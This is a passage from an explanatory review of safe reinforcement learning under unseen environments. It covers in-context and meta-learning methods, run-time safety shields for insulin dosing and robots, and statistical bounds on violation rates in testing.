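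Two further tasks used this set-up with simulated Point and Car robots, which moved in a continuous arena and could not sense goals or hazards at a distance. In the last two tasks, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a four-legged one (Ant) incurred a cost when they exceeded a hidden speed limit. The speed limits used in testing did not occur in training but came from the same range, so these environments were unseen but in distribution.

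SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five tasks. Larger budgets led to more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. The early episodes therefore had the highest cost, as in the two-door example.

The closest competitor was safe algorithm distillation (Safe AD). It records how a safe learning algorithm, here PPO-Lagrangian, improves in each training environment, then trains a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. The transformer should learn to imitate the process of improvement as well as the final behaviour. Safe AD learned more slowly than SCARED on the grid. On the navigation tasks it reached more goals over time without reducing its cost, and on Ant its cost rose while its reward fell.

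### How much history the agent needs

Moeini and colleagues compared context lengths of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps on the grid. SCARED did poorly with short contexts and better with long ones. A context of 1,500 steps holds all fifty episodes, but one of 150 steps holds only five full episodes, so an agent that hit an obstacle in the first episode may no longer have a record of it in the seventh.

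Safe AD, by contrast, did worse as its context grew from 100 to 1,000 steps. Moeini and colleagues suggest that connecting an action with its distant consequences is harder when learning from fixed recordings than when interacting with the environment. Network size made little difference to SCARED but a large difference to Safe AD. When trained on only 5% of its recordings, Safe AD behaved at random on the test layouts.

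### Better recordings and a multiplier that keeps working

Some of Safe AD's weakness came from the recordings it was trained to imitate. In a follow-up, Kwon and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the SCARED paper, replaced the recordings of PPO-Lagrangian with recordings of a purpose-built teacher. The teacher first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, taking more risks when more of the budget remains. Once it has found the goal or exceeded the limit, it switches to the best behaviour it knows that fits the remaining budget. They also varied the budget between recordings and used 64 to 309 training tasks, compared with 8 per environment in the earlier version.

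With the old recordings, the Car robot reached the goal in about 5% of episodes and HalfCheetah's reward was negative. With the new ones, the Car robot succeeded in 49% of its final episodes and HalfCheetah earned a reward of about 207. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different test tasks. It also cannot distinguish the effect of the better teacher from that of the larger number of tasks.

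Kwon and colleagues then added a multiplier, λ, that keeps changing after training. Their method, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λĉ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and predicted costs of 1 and 0, then λ = 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.36 and 0.64. The multiplier starts at zero in each new environment, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that does not.

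The table compares the two methods on unseen tasks. The reward is the average over the last three episodes, which for the Point and Car robots is the share of those episodes that reached the goal. The other figures cover all episodes. Each deployment had its own budget, and the second column gives the midpoint of the range it came from.

| Task | Average budget | Reward, Safe AD | Reward, A-Lag | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, A-Lag | Episodes over budget, Safe AD | Episodes over budget, A-Lag |
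|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (13×13) | 8 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Point | 30 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car | 30 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 7.5 | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 7.5 | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

Every average cost in the table is below the average budget, but between 12% and 36% of episodes exceeded their budget. On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time (12 units instead of 6). The multiplier raised Ant's average cost from 3.54 to 4.08, so A-Lag's advantage there came from differences between the trained networks.

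A-Lag's violations were most common in the first episode, before the multiplier had any cost to respond to. Kwon and colleagues did not test SCARED, and the SCARED paper reports average and maximum costs but no violation rates, so there is no direct comparison between SCARED and these improved versions of Safe AD. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a run-time shield that filters the actions of such policies by their predicted future cost.

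### Changing the weights instead

Meta-learning also trains on many environments, but many of its methods adapt to a new one by updating the network's weights. MAML searches for starting weights that need only a few updates to adapt. A safety version of it subtracts a penalty for cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a newer method, SafeMeta, as learning a one-step rule for safe updates.

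Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with SafeMeta and with MAML with a penalty. MAML with a penalty failed to combine safety with high reward in any of the tasks. SafeMeta earned more reward on the speed-limit tasks but did not reduce its violations, and neither method responded to changes in the budget. The researchers argue that a few weight updates do not preserve the details of past experience. A transformer can look up that the cell to the agent's left had an obstacle in the third episode, whereas a weight update only shifts the policy slightly in a direction that would have done better on average.

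The curves do not entirely support using memory. On the speed-limit tasks, Kwon and colleagues report that SafeMeta's reward stayed near 210 from one episode to the next, at an average cost of about 2.5. They take this as a sign that it hardly adapts. It also means that SafeMeta's first episode was about as good as its last, which matters when early mistakes are serious. These figures come from a different protocol, so they do not show whether SafeMeta is safer than A-Lag.

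SafeMeta did better in an independent test. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) used a 7×7 grid in which only the randomness of the agent's moves varied between environments. SafeMeta and the three other methods all stayed within budget in all ten test environments. But all four started from the same policy, which the researchers had computed to be safe at the highest level of randomness, so the result may be due as much to that policy as to the updates. None of the methods used a transformer that reads its history, so the test does not show whether updates or memory work better.

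Ni and Kamgarpour's own method chooses between ready-made policies:

1. In simulation, collect enough environments that almost any new one will be close to one of them, and find a near-optimal policy for each.
2. Find one further policy that meets the constraint in all of them with a margin to spare.
3. In the new environment, start with this safe policy.
4. Pick the candidate from step 1 with the highest predicted reward and follow it in a small share of episodes.
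5. If the measured reward or cost differs too much from the prediction, discard the candidate and try the next. Otherwise, use it more often.

The method's total shortfall from the best possible reward was about half that of the best of the other three methods. With high probability, every mixture it uses meets the constraint. This holds only if a single policy is safe in every possible environment and the new environment comes from the training distribution.

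The guarantee limits expected cost. Suppose the budget is 1.5, the safe policy costs 0.5 and an untested candidate could cost up to 10. If the agent follows the candidate with probability α, the expected cost is at most 0.5 + 9.5α. This is within budget when α is at most about 0.105, so the agent could follow a dangerous policy for a whole episode about one time in ten and still satisfy the guarantee.

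Other guarantees for updating policies are weaker in a new environment. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) bounds constraint violations on average over tasks, and the bound tightens as the tasks become more alike. *SafeAdapt* (2026) restricts the updated weights to a region in which the policy provably stays safe on its original task, but this offers no assurance about new hazards.

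### Evidence that comes before the accident

An agent can learn from a hazard only if it receives a cost for encountering it. A contact sensor detects when a robot hits a pillar, and a glucose monitor shows when a dose was too large. A household robot may get no signal when it frightens a child, and its context would then be the same as if nothing had happened. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a signal and that hazards missing from the cost remain a risk.

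For memory to help, the hazard also has to stay in the same place between episodes. If the hazard in the two-door building moved to a random door before every episode, a policy with memory would do no better than one without.

Even with perfect feedback, an agent's first contact with a hazard remains a problem. In Kwon and colleagues' navigation tasks, the teacher treats ground as harmless until it has incurred a cost there, and a transformer that imitates the teacher learns to do the same.

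In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) learn a function that estimates the probability that the agent can avoid unsafe regions indefinitely, given its physical state and its belief about which task it faces. They use the function both to filter actions and to train the policy. In the two-door building, before the robot has tried either door, the function's value would be 0.5 if the robot had to choose blindly and 0.95 if it could use the window. An agent that used this function to choose its actions would therefore have a reason to look first.

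## Shields that check actions while the agent runs

A policy can remember everything that has happened in a building and still choose a dangerous action. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. If it predicts a violation, it blocks the action or makes it less likely. The blocking classifier in Kenton and colleagues' lava grids was a simple shield that recognised moves resembling past accidents. A predictive shield uses a model of the dynamics to forecast the outcome of each action the policy proposes, then penalises or removes the risky ones. Developers can add such a shield to a trained policy, and it can adjust to a new environment if its forecasts adjust too.

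### Checking a dose of insulin

Kwon and colleagues built a predictive shield for the diabetes policies that had lost their safety margins on unseen patients. Glucose counts as too low below 70 mg/dL and too high above 180. Every five minutes, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60, the shield strongly favours a rescue meal, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalises every dose of insulin. This rule needs no forecast.
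2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield makes no forecasts, because small prediction errors in this range can trigger one unnecessary rescue meal after another.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, the shield takes the few insulin doses with the highest probability under the policy and pairs each with every possible meal size.
4. A forecaster predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair. The shield penalises a pair if the prediction falls below 80 at any point or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180.
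5. The program draws an action from the adjusted probabilities. If every pair passes, the forecasts change nothing.

A penalty multiplies an action's probability by e^β, where β is −5, −10 or −15, and the program then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = −5, a flagged dose's probability drops from 70% to about 1.5%. If every checked pair fails, they all receive the same penalty, so their relative order stays the same and probability shifts to doses the forecaster didn't check. A fixed rule limits this effect by penalising all but the two lowest dose settings while glucose is between 70 and 180.

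### A guarantee for one forecast

The shield's safety theorem assumes that, for any action, the forecaster has a probability of at least 1 − α of never overestimating glucose by more than ε during the forecast. If the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, every action that passes the check satisfies

P(glucose stays at or above 70 throughout the forecast) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 10, an action passes only if predicted glucose never falls below 80, so true glucose never falls below 70 if the prediction is at most 10 too high.

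The theorem covers a single two-hour forecast, and the risk adds up over repeated forecasts. If each of the 84 two-hour periods in a week had an independent 1% chance of an unexpected low, the chance of at least one that week would be 57%. If the weekly risk is bounded by the sum of the separate risks, keeping it below 1% would require an α of about 0.012%.

Comparing several candidates also weakens the guarantee, because an action is more likely to pass if its forecast happens to be too high. With ten candidates, the chance that the chosen one has such an error can be as high as 10α. The theorem does not apply to actions that the shield merely made less likely, or to those it allowed without a forecast while glucose was between 60 and 80.

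The margin's size is another weakness. Kwon and colleagues chose 10 mg/dL because it is roughly twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.42 (the root mean square over the forecast), but the theorem depends on the largest overestimate in the two hours. In a separate test on what the paper calls the unseen test set, the average absolute error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30.0 for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine cohorts. These averages include harmless underestimates, but they suggest that α could be far above 1% for some patients.

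### The forecaster's data on test patients

The policies in this benchmark are zero-shot, but the forecaster uses data from each test patient. It is based on a function encoder, a method that describes an unknown system as a weighted mix of functions learned in advance. Here the functions are neural networks that each predict how glucose will change. The weights w come from past periods in the patient's own record:

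w = the weights that minimise ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖².

G contains the networks' predictions for those periods, y contains the changes that actually occurred, and λ discourages large weights.

Suppose two networks predicted that one past dose would lower a patient's glucose by 20 and 60 mg/dL, and the true fall was 50. For another dose they predicted 10 and 40, and the true fall was 32.5. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 fit both cases exactly. If the networks predict falls of 30 and 100 for a new dose, the weighted forecast is a fall of 82.5. Starting from 150, glucose would reach 67.5, so the shield penalises the dose. For a patient whose weights were equal, the forecast fall would be 65, glucose would reach 85, and the dose would pass.

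Until a patient has enough history for a forecast, only the fixed rules apply.

Kwon and colleagues trained the networks on 15 days of simulated data per age group and evaluated them on another 5 days. They do not say whether the test patients also appeared in the training data. If they did, the test patients were unseen environments for the policy but not for the shield. This matters because most of the forecast accuracy came from the shared networks. Personal weights reduced the forecast error by only 1% to 10% compared with fixed weights, which were themselves averages over the test patients.

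### Gains and side effects

The table shows how the shield changed two measures, in percentage points. Variability is the standard deviation of a patient's glucose as a percentage of its mean, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Algorithm | Time in range, type 1 | Variability, type 1 | Time in range, type 2 with pump | Variability, type 2 with pump | Time in range, type 2 without pump | Variability, type 2 without pump |
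|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.05 | −3.21 | +14.15 | −5.50 | +4.46 | +4.39 |
| CPO | +4.70 | −2.56 | +13.54 | −6.68 | +5.17 | −2.83 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | −3.92 | +12.73 | −0.75 | +0.93 | +4.95 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | −1.16 | +7.96 | +0.04 | +11.80 | −7.28 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.79 | −0.35 | +4.13 | −0.75 | +0.67 | +5.49 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | −4.26 | +3.48 | −0.40 | +5.44 | −1.53 |
| CUP | −0.22 | −0.72 | +4.22 | +0.53 | +3.66 | −3.85 |
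| PCPO | −0.14 | −3.58 | +2.00 | −0.09 | +2.92 | −0.49 |

With the shield, the averages met both clinical requirements (time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) in 14 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and condition, compared with 2 without it.

The size of the gains is uncertain. The gains in the table average 8.9 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 7.8 for CPO across the three conditions. In a later test in the same paper, also with patients who always followed the advice, the gains were 5.6 and 3.5. They were similar, at 5.0 and 3.6, when patients followed only half of the recommendations. The large gain for CRPO without a pump has a standard deviation of exactly zero, so it may come from a single training run. The fixed cap on doses may also explain part of the improvement, since the main comparison does not separate its effect from that of the forecasts.

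In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue meals caused this by raising glucose abruptly. The event rates fit this explanation. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, the rate of low glucose fell from 20.8% to 14.0% while the rate of high glucose rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

A simpler shield used fixed rules modelled on the safety features of insulin pumps. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, it cut low glucose from 12.4% to 1.8%, whereas the predictive shield cut it only to 5.5%. But the fixed rules also raised high glucose from 0.3% to 7.1% and worsened the overall risk index, while the predictive shield lowered high glucose as well.

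Neither shield could make up for a weak policy. PCPO, which had failed in training, stayed below 46% time in range in every condition with the predictive shield. This shield only reweights the actions the policy proposes, so it can help little if the policy gives good actions almost no probability. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, PCPO did slightly better with the fixed rules than with the predictive shield, because the rules can override the policy.

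Forecasting every candidate is also slow. For most algorithms, the evaluation took 30 to 40 times as long with the predictive shield as without it. This is acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart, but a fast robot would need a faster check.

### Inferring friction from recent movements

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, used a function encoder to infer a robot's dynamics from its recent movements. Their simulated robots faced a new combination of gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction in each episode, and no sensor reported these values. The forecast of the next state is

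ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g come from training on 1,000 earlier episodes and stay fixed. The program recalculates the coefficients b from recent movements, just as the diabetes forecaster fits its weights to a patient. The policy also receives the coefficients as input, so it can drive differently on a slippery floor without changing its weights.

The shield then checks actions in five steps:

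1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single step could reach one, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each action, and sometimes the one after.
4. The shield scores each action by its predicted distance from danger minus a safety margin.
5. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest.

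Looking only one or two steps ahead keeps the check fast. The check added 5% to 45% to the running time, and the shield examined candidates in 7% to 29% of steps. But with such a short horizon, the shield may react too late if a heavy robot needs many steps to stop.

### A margin based on recent errors

The safety margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past forecast errors to bound the next one. The bound Γ is the ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of t past errors, where δ is the accepted failure rate. For 100 errors and δ = 2%, this is the 99th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks, the probability that it exceeds Γ is at most 2/101, or just under 2%.

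The shield subtracts 2Γ from the predicted distance because the forecasts of the robot's and the hazard's positions could both be wrong. If Γ is 1.5 centimetres, an action with a predicted distance of 4 centimetres scores 1 and passes, while one with a predicted distance of 2.5 centimetres scores −0.5 and fails.

This calculation requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A moving robot breaks this assumption. If it has driven straight for 100 steps, its past errors may all be small, and the first sharp turn beside a hazard may produce a much larger one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use only errors from the current episode, during which friction and mass stay constant. They also use an adaptive version of the method that keeps adjusting Γ. This version aims for the right failure rate over time, but failures can still cluster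 near hazards. The shield also runs without the conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, while it is collecting errors and the environment is still new.

Their theorem assumes that each forecast error stays within Γ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is the average probability that no safe action exists. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. Even if a safe action always exists, the limit is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The unshielded base policy, trained with RCPO, was already below 2% in five of the eight tasks during training, so for those tasks the theorem guarantees no improvement.

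### Tests with unseen friction and mass

Kwon and colleagues trained wheeled and point-shaped robots with each physical parameter between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles, with a cost budget of zero. The six comparison algorithms received the true parameter values, whereas the shielded policies had to infer them.

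The best results came from combining the shield with training that penalises an action when similar actions have a high expected cost. This combination consistently achieved high reward with few unsafe steps. The shield and the modified training each did well alone, but less consistently. CPO and Saute also kept costs low, but earned less reward. Because the dynamics and the number of obstacles changed together, the test does not show how much of the benefit came from adapting to the dynamics.

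Results from training were more mixed. Kwon and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions between 5 and 50 in all eight tasks. The combined method took unsafe steps less often than the base policy in 19 of the 32 cases, and adding candidates did not reliably help. They attribute this to forecast errors, which can give an unsafe action a good score.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers have long used a related tool, the control barrier function. It assigns each state s a number h(s) that is zero or more when the state is safe, and the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

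dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α(h) = 0.5h. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres away, so it never hits the wall. dh/dt is hard to calculate in a new environment because it depends on the dynamics. An action that slows the robot enough on a dry floor may not do so on a wet one. Kwon and colleagues note that a valid barrier usually requires an explicit model or firm limits on the hidden parameters. Their own shield does not need to learn a barrier function, but it assumes a limit on how far the robot can move in one step. If a lighter robot or a smoother floor raises that limit, the distance at which the policy may act freely must also increase.

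### Comparing future cost with the remaining budget

The diabetes and robot shields predict physical states. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* predicts cost instead, and adds its shield to SCARED, the method that adapts from its history with fixed weights. For each candidate action a, the shield calculates

b(a) = B − Q(z, a).

B is the remaining budget, z is a compressed summary of the state and the context, and Q is the highest of four critics' estimates of future cost. If b(a) is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(b(a)). Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged.

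This check can correct a policy that relies on old costs. The earlier robot, for example, had 5 units left and crossed a marked zone again, at a cost of 7 instead of the 4 it had learned. If the critics have learned from the first crossing to predict 7, then b = −2 and the shield reduces the weight of crossing again by 86%. If they still predict 4, the shield leaves that weight unchanged.

The deployed version is more lenient than this formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25, or by 1.5 for the navigation robots. A navigation robot with 5 units left would be treated as having 7.5, so the second crossing would pass even with the correct prediction.

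The paper's main theorem concerns how much of the margin can disappear in one step:

b(best candidate at the next step) ≥ b(a) − Δ − Lε.

Δ is the amount by which the critics underestimate the cost of this step plus the cheapest continuation. ε is the error in predicting the next summary z, and L limits how strongly that error can affect the critics. If b(a) = 2, Δ = 0.5 and Lε = 0.5, the next margin is at least 1. The errors add up over an episode, so a total of 0.1 per step could use up 7.5 units of budget in the 75 steps of a navigation episode. The theorem uses the actual remaining budget, not the enlarged one, and the researchers state that it does not certify the safety of the whole system.

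They tested the shield on SCARED's five benchmarks, two of which (the speed-limit tasks) are in distribution. After a few episodes, the shielded agent earned more reward than SCARED in four of the five benchmarks, and its average cost was equal or lower in all five. In the grid, average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. On Ant, reward rose by 31% and cost fell by 74%. On HalfCheetah, reward fell by 39% and cost fell by 81%. HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in predicting z, which may have made the shield too cautious.

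The Point and Car robots initially incurred more cost with the shield than without it. The shielded agent's cost fell below the unshielded agent's only in the third episode on Point and the second on Car. A critic that learns about hidden hazards from the context has little information about them before the robot has touched any.

A filter that only discourages actions would be unlikely to raise reward so much. But the shield's networks trained together with the policy and changed its internal representation, so some of the gain may come from training rather than the run-time check.

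The researchers also varied the budget. The shielded agent had the highest total reward in four of the five benchmarks and usually kept its average cost within the budget. Limiting the average over all episodes is a weaker requirement than SCARED's limit on each one. Violations occurred mostly at budgets near zero, where small errors in the predicted cost matter most. An error of 0.5 rarely changes a decision when 10 units remain, but it can change most decisions when 0.2 remain. The gradual penalty is also poorly suited to banning catastrophes, because an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe with a cost of 1 keeps 37% of its weight when no budget is left. The paper also tested a strict version that removes every action with a negative margin. It performed similarly in most tasks but incurred more cost on HalfCheetah.

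## How to test safety in unseen environments and what a test proves

The evidence for shields, as for the other methods, comes from a limited number of test environments. How much it proves depends on how the researchers chose those environments and what they counted in them.

### Setting up the test

Researchers should set aside the test environments before any tuning and use a separate set for choices such as a shield's safety margin or which trained policy to keep. If they tune on the test environments, they will tend to pick a policy that happened to do well there.

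Evaluators should also count violations and timeouts separately. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), Hsu, Ren and colleagues sent a four-legged robot through ten real indoor spaces, three times each. Their success and safety rates correspond to 23 runs that reached the target, 4 collisions and 3 timeouts. The 77% success rate alone would not show that four of the seven failures were collisions.

Separate results for each environment can reveal a fault that an average hides. The robot's three timeouts all occurred in the same room, where a safety override kept steering it away from the centre. With a smaller safety margin, the robot reached its target there. That result helps locate the fault, but a designer who adopted the smaller margin would need to test it in new rooms.

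Training involves chance too, so even a long evaluation of one trained policy measures only that policy, not the training method. If a method produces an unsafe policy in one training run out of five, a study with five runs has a 33% chance of missing the problem, and a study with ten has an 11% chance. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of runs affected their results in *CRAX*, a suite of fast simulated safety tasks. As they added training runs with different random seeds, the confidence intervals around their scores shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten. These intervals describe the average over runs, but for safety the worst run also matters.

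### New squares on the same chessboard

An environment can be new to the agent without being very different from those it knows. Moeini and colleagues illustrate this with a chessboard in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose all the goals are on black squares in training and on white squares in testing. No test goal occurred in training, but every white square lies next to black ones, so the agent may reach it by interpolation, blending routes it already knows. A goal beyond the edge of the board would require extrapolation, applying what the agent learned outside the range of its training data.

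The speed-limit tasks in the same paper resemble the chessboard. The limits are multiples between 0.5 and 1.0 in steps of 0.05, so a test value of 0.75 could have training values of 0.70 and 0.80 on either side. The paper's navigation tasks, in which hazards and goals move from the centre to the edge, require more extrapolation.

Interpolation can be dangerous too. Suppose a robot has learned to pass to the left of a pillar that stands right of its path, and to the right of one that stands left of its path. If the pillar is in the middle, a blend of the two routes leads into it. An environment can also combine familiar features in a new way. For example, a robot may be heavy and the floor slippery, when training included only heavy robots on dry floors and light ones on slippery floors. An average over such tests doesn't show where violations occur, so researchers should report violation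 rates for each parameter value, inside and outside the training range.

### No violations in 100 environments

Suppose a fixed policy goes through n environments, drawn independently from the distribution it will face in use, and violates its constraint in none of them. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

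(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 100, the limit is 2.95%, or about 3%. A policy with a higher violation rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1% takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

environments without a violation. A single violation in 100 environments raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%.

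Here, n is the number of environments, not episodes. A hundred episodes in one building may show that the policy is safe in that building, but they provide only one sample from the distribution of buildings.

The calculation also shows the harm in tuning on the test set. A policy with a violation rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 environments without a violation. If a developer tests 20 such policies, each on its own random sample of 100 environments, and keeps the best, there is a 62% chance that at least one completes its test without a violation.

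A test with few environments can support only a weak claim, even if every result is good. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports collision rates for a driving agent on a road merge, which is its main benchmark, and on three held-out layouts: a highway, an intersection and a racetrack. An added safety layer reduced collisions on all three held-out layouts, by different amounts. The paper presents this as a stress test, not a claim of universal transfer. That caution is justified, because even if the three layouts were random draws from all possible roads, the layer might fail to help on as many as 63% of them.

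The 3% limit on p applies only if deployment draws from the test distribution, because p depends on how often each kind of environment occurs. Suppose a policy always crashes on icy floors and never anywhere else, and 1% of environments in the test distribution have icy floors. Its violation rate on that distribution is 1%, so it has a 37% chance of completing 100 test environments without a violation. In a winter deployment where 40% of environments have icy floors, its violation rate is 40%.

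The designer can still derive a weaker limit if they know how far the test and deployment distributions can differ. If no environment is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, the violation rate in deployment is at most k times the limit for testing. With k = 5, a limit of 3% becomes 15%. If deployment includes a kind of environment that the test distribution lacks, no finite k exists, and a larger test from the same distribution does not change that.

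### Limits calculated from the training environments

The zero-violation calculation requires environments that played no part in training. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead limits the expected failure rate in new environments by using the results in the training environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted such a bound from supervised learning to robot policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

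C_new(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

- P is a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws the policy it will use.
- C_new(P) is the expected cost in a new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, it is the collision rate.
- C_train(P) is the average cost in the N training environments.
- P₀ is a distribution over policies that the designer fixes before seeing any of those N environments.
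- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. It has a similar role to the mutual information in Bertran and colleagues' bound, since a policy that memorises its environments usually has to move a long way.
- δ is the accepted chance that the sample of training environments was so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

Suppose policies drawn from P collide in 5% of training runs, the divergence is 20 and δ is 0.01. With 1,000 training environments, the square root is 0.12 and the bound is 17%. With 100, the square root is 0.37 and the bound is 42%.

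Training can minimise the right-hand side directly, so the square root acts as a regulariser. Majumdar and colleagues then calculate the final limit from a tighter version of the bound. For a policy distribution with no training failures, no divergence, 1,000 training environments and δ = 0.01, the formula above gives a limit of 6.6% and the tighter version gives 0.9%. A test with no failures in 1,000 fresh environments would give 0.5% at the same confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore most useful when environments are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

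Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 training environments to obtain a guarantee that a simulated ground vehicle would cross new obstacle fields without a collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. For a small drone, the guarantee was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in new obstacle courses. These trials are consistent with the guarantee, but also with a failure rate as high as 28%.

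Like the zero-violation calculation, the bound requires training and test environments to be independent draws from the same distribution. Majumdar and colleagues derive another version for a shifted test distribution, but the designer has to supply a limit B on the size of the shift. When KL divergence measures the shift, the bound is B plus the average of e^(C − 1), where C is the cost of a training run. This average is at least e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the designer cannot use this version to certify a failure rate below 37%, even if the policy never failed in training.

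### From simulated rooms to ten real ones

Hsu and colleagues combined a PAC-Bayes bound with a shield. Their robot navigates by camera, and its training has two stages before deployment:

1. In the Sim stage, it trains in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture. One policy learns to reach the target and a backup policy learns to keep clear of obstacles. A safety critic predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if the backup policy takes over after the next action. The policy that heads for the target also receives a short list of random numbers, which makes it choose different routes. The distribution of these numbers serves as P₀.
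2. In the Lab stage, the program fixes the weights of both policies and adjusts only the distribution of the random numbers, which becomes P. It uses 1,000 more rooms with realistic layouts. Despite the stage's name, these are also simulated.
3. In the Real stage, the robot enters new rooms without further training. The backup policy overrides any action for which the critic predicts too little clearance.

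The critic learns from distances, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. The table compares the full method with a version that has no shield and with Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic, which learns only from whether a collision occurred. Safety is the share of runs without a collision, and δ is 0.01.

| Method | Guaranteed safety | Measured safety, unseen simulated rooms | Measured safety, real rooms |
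|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes with shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| PAC-Bayes without shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues' critic | none | 71.3% | 66.7% |

(One passage in the paper calls 79.4% the bound, but its results table lists that figure as measured safety.)

Measured safety was above the guarantee in every setting Hsu and colleagues tested. In a simpler set of simulated rooms, using 1,000 environments instead of 100 in the Lab stage raised the guarantee from 79.3% to 91.1% but left measured safety at 95.4%. Their project page gives a range of 70–90% for the guarantees, but this leaves out the rooms with the most furniture, where the guarantee was only 63.0% with 1,000 environments.

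The trials in real rooms are weaker evidence for the guarantee than the simulated trials. Hsu and colleagues assume that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, but they picked ten locations that resembled those rooms instead of drawing them at random. Even if the runs were independent, 4 collisions in 30 runs would give a 95% upper limit of 28% on the collision rate, barely below the 29.2% the guarantee permits. Runs in the same room are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

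A guarantee that allows collisions in 29% of runs is also far too weak where a collision would be catastrophic. Hsu and colleagues would need about 10,000 Lab environments to certify a rate of 0.1% with the tighter bound and the same δ, even with no collisions in any of them and no divergence from P₀. Because the bound limits an average, the robot could still collide every time in a particular room.

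### A drone trained on a simplified model

When engineers know how the training dynamics differ from the real ones, they can analyse that difference directly. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, do this for systems in which an inner part affects an outer part but not the reverse. For example, a drone's tilt affects its movement through the air, but its position does not affect how it tilts. They train the policy in a simplified simulator where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a separate controller takes time to turn it to the commanded tilt.

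If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode in the simplified simulator is at most δ, the theorem guarantees that the full drone stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start, where tracking error is the difference between the actual and commanded tilt. D is an upper bound on the total expected change in the commands over the episode. At each step, the new tracking error is at most α times the old one plus β times the change in the command. L bounds how much a tracking error can change the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity.

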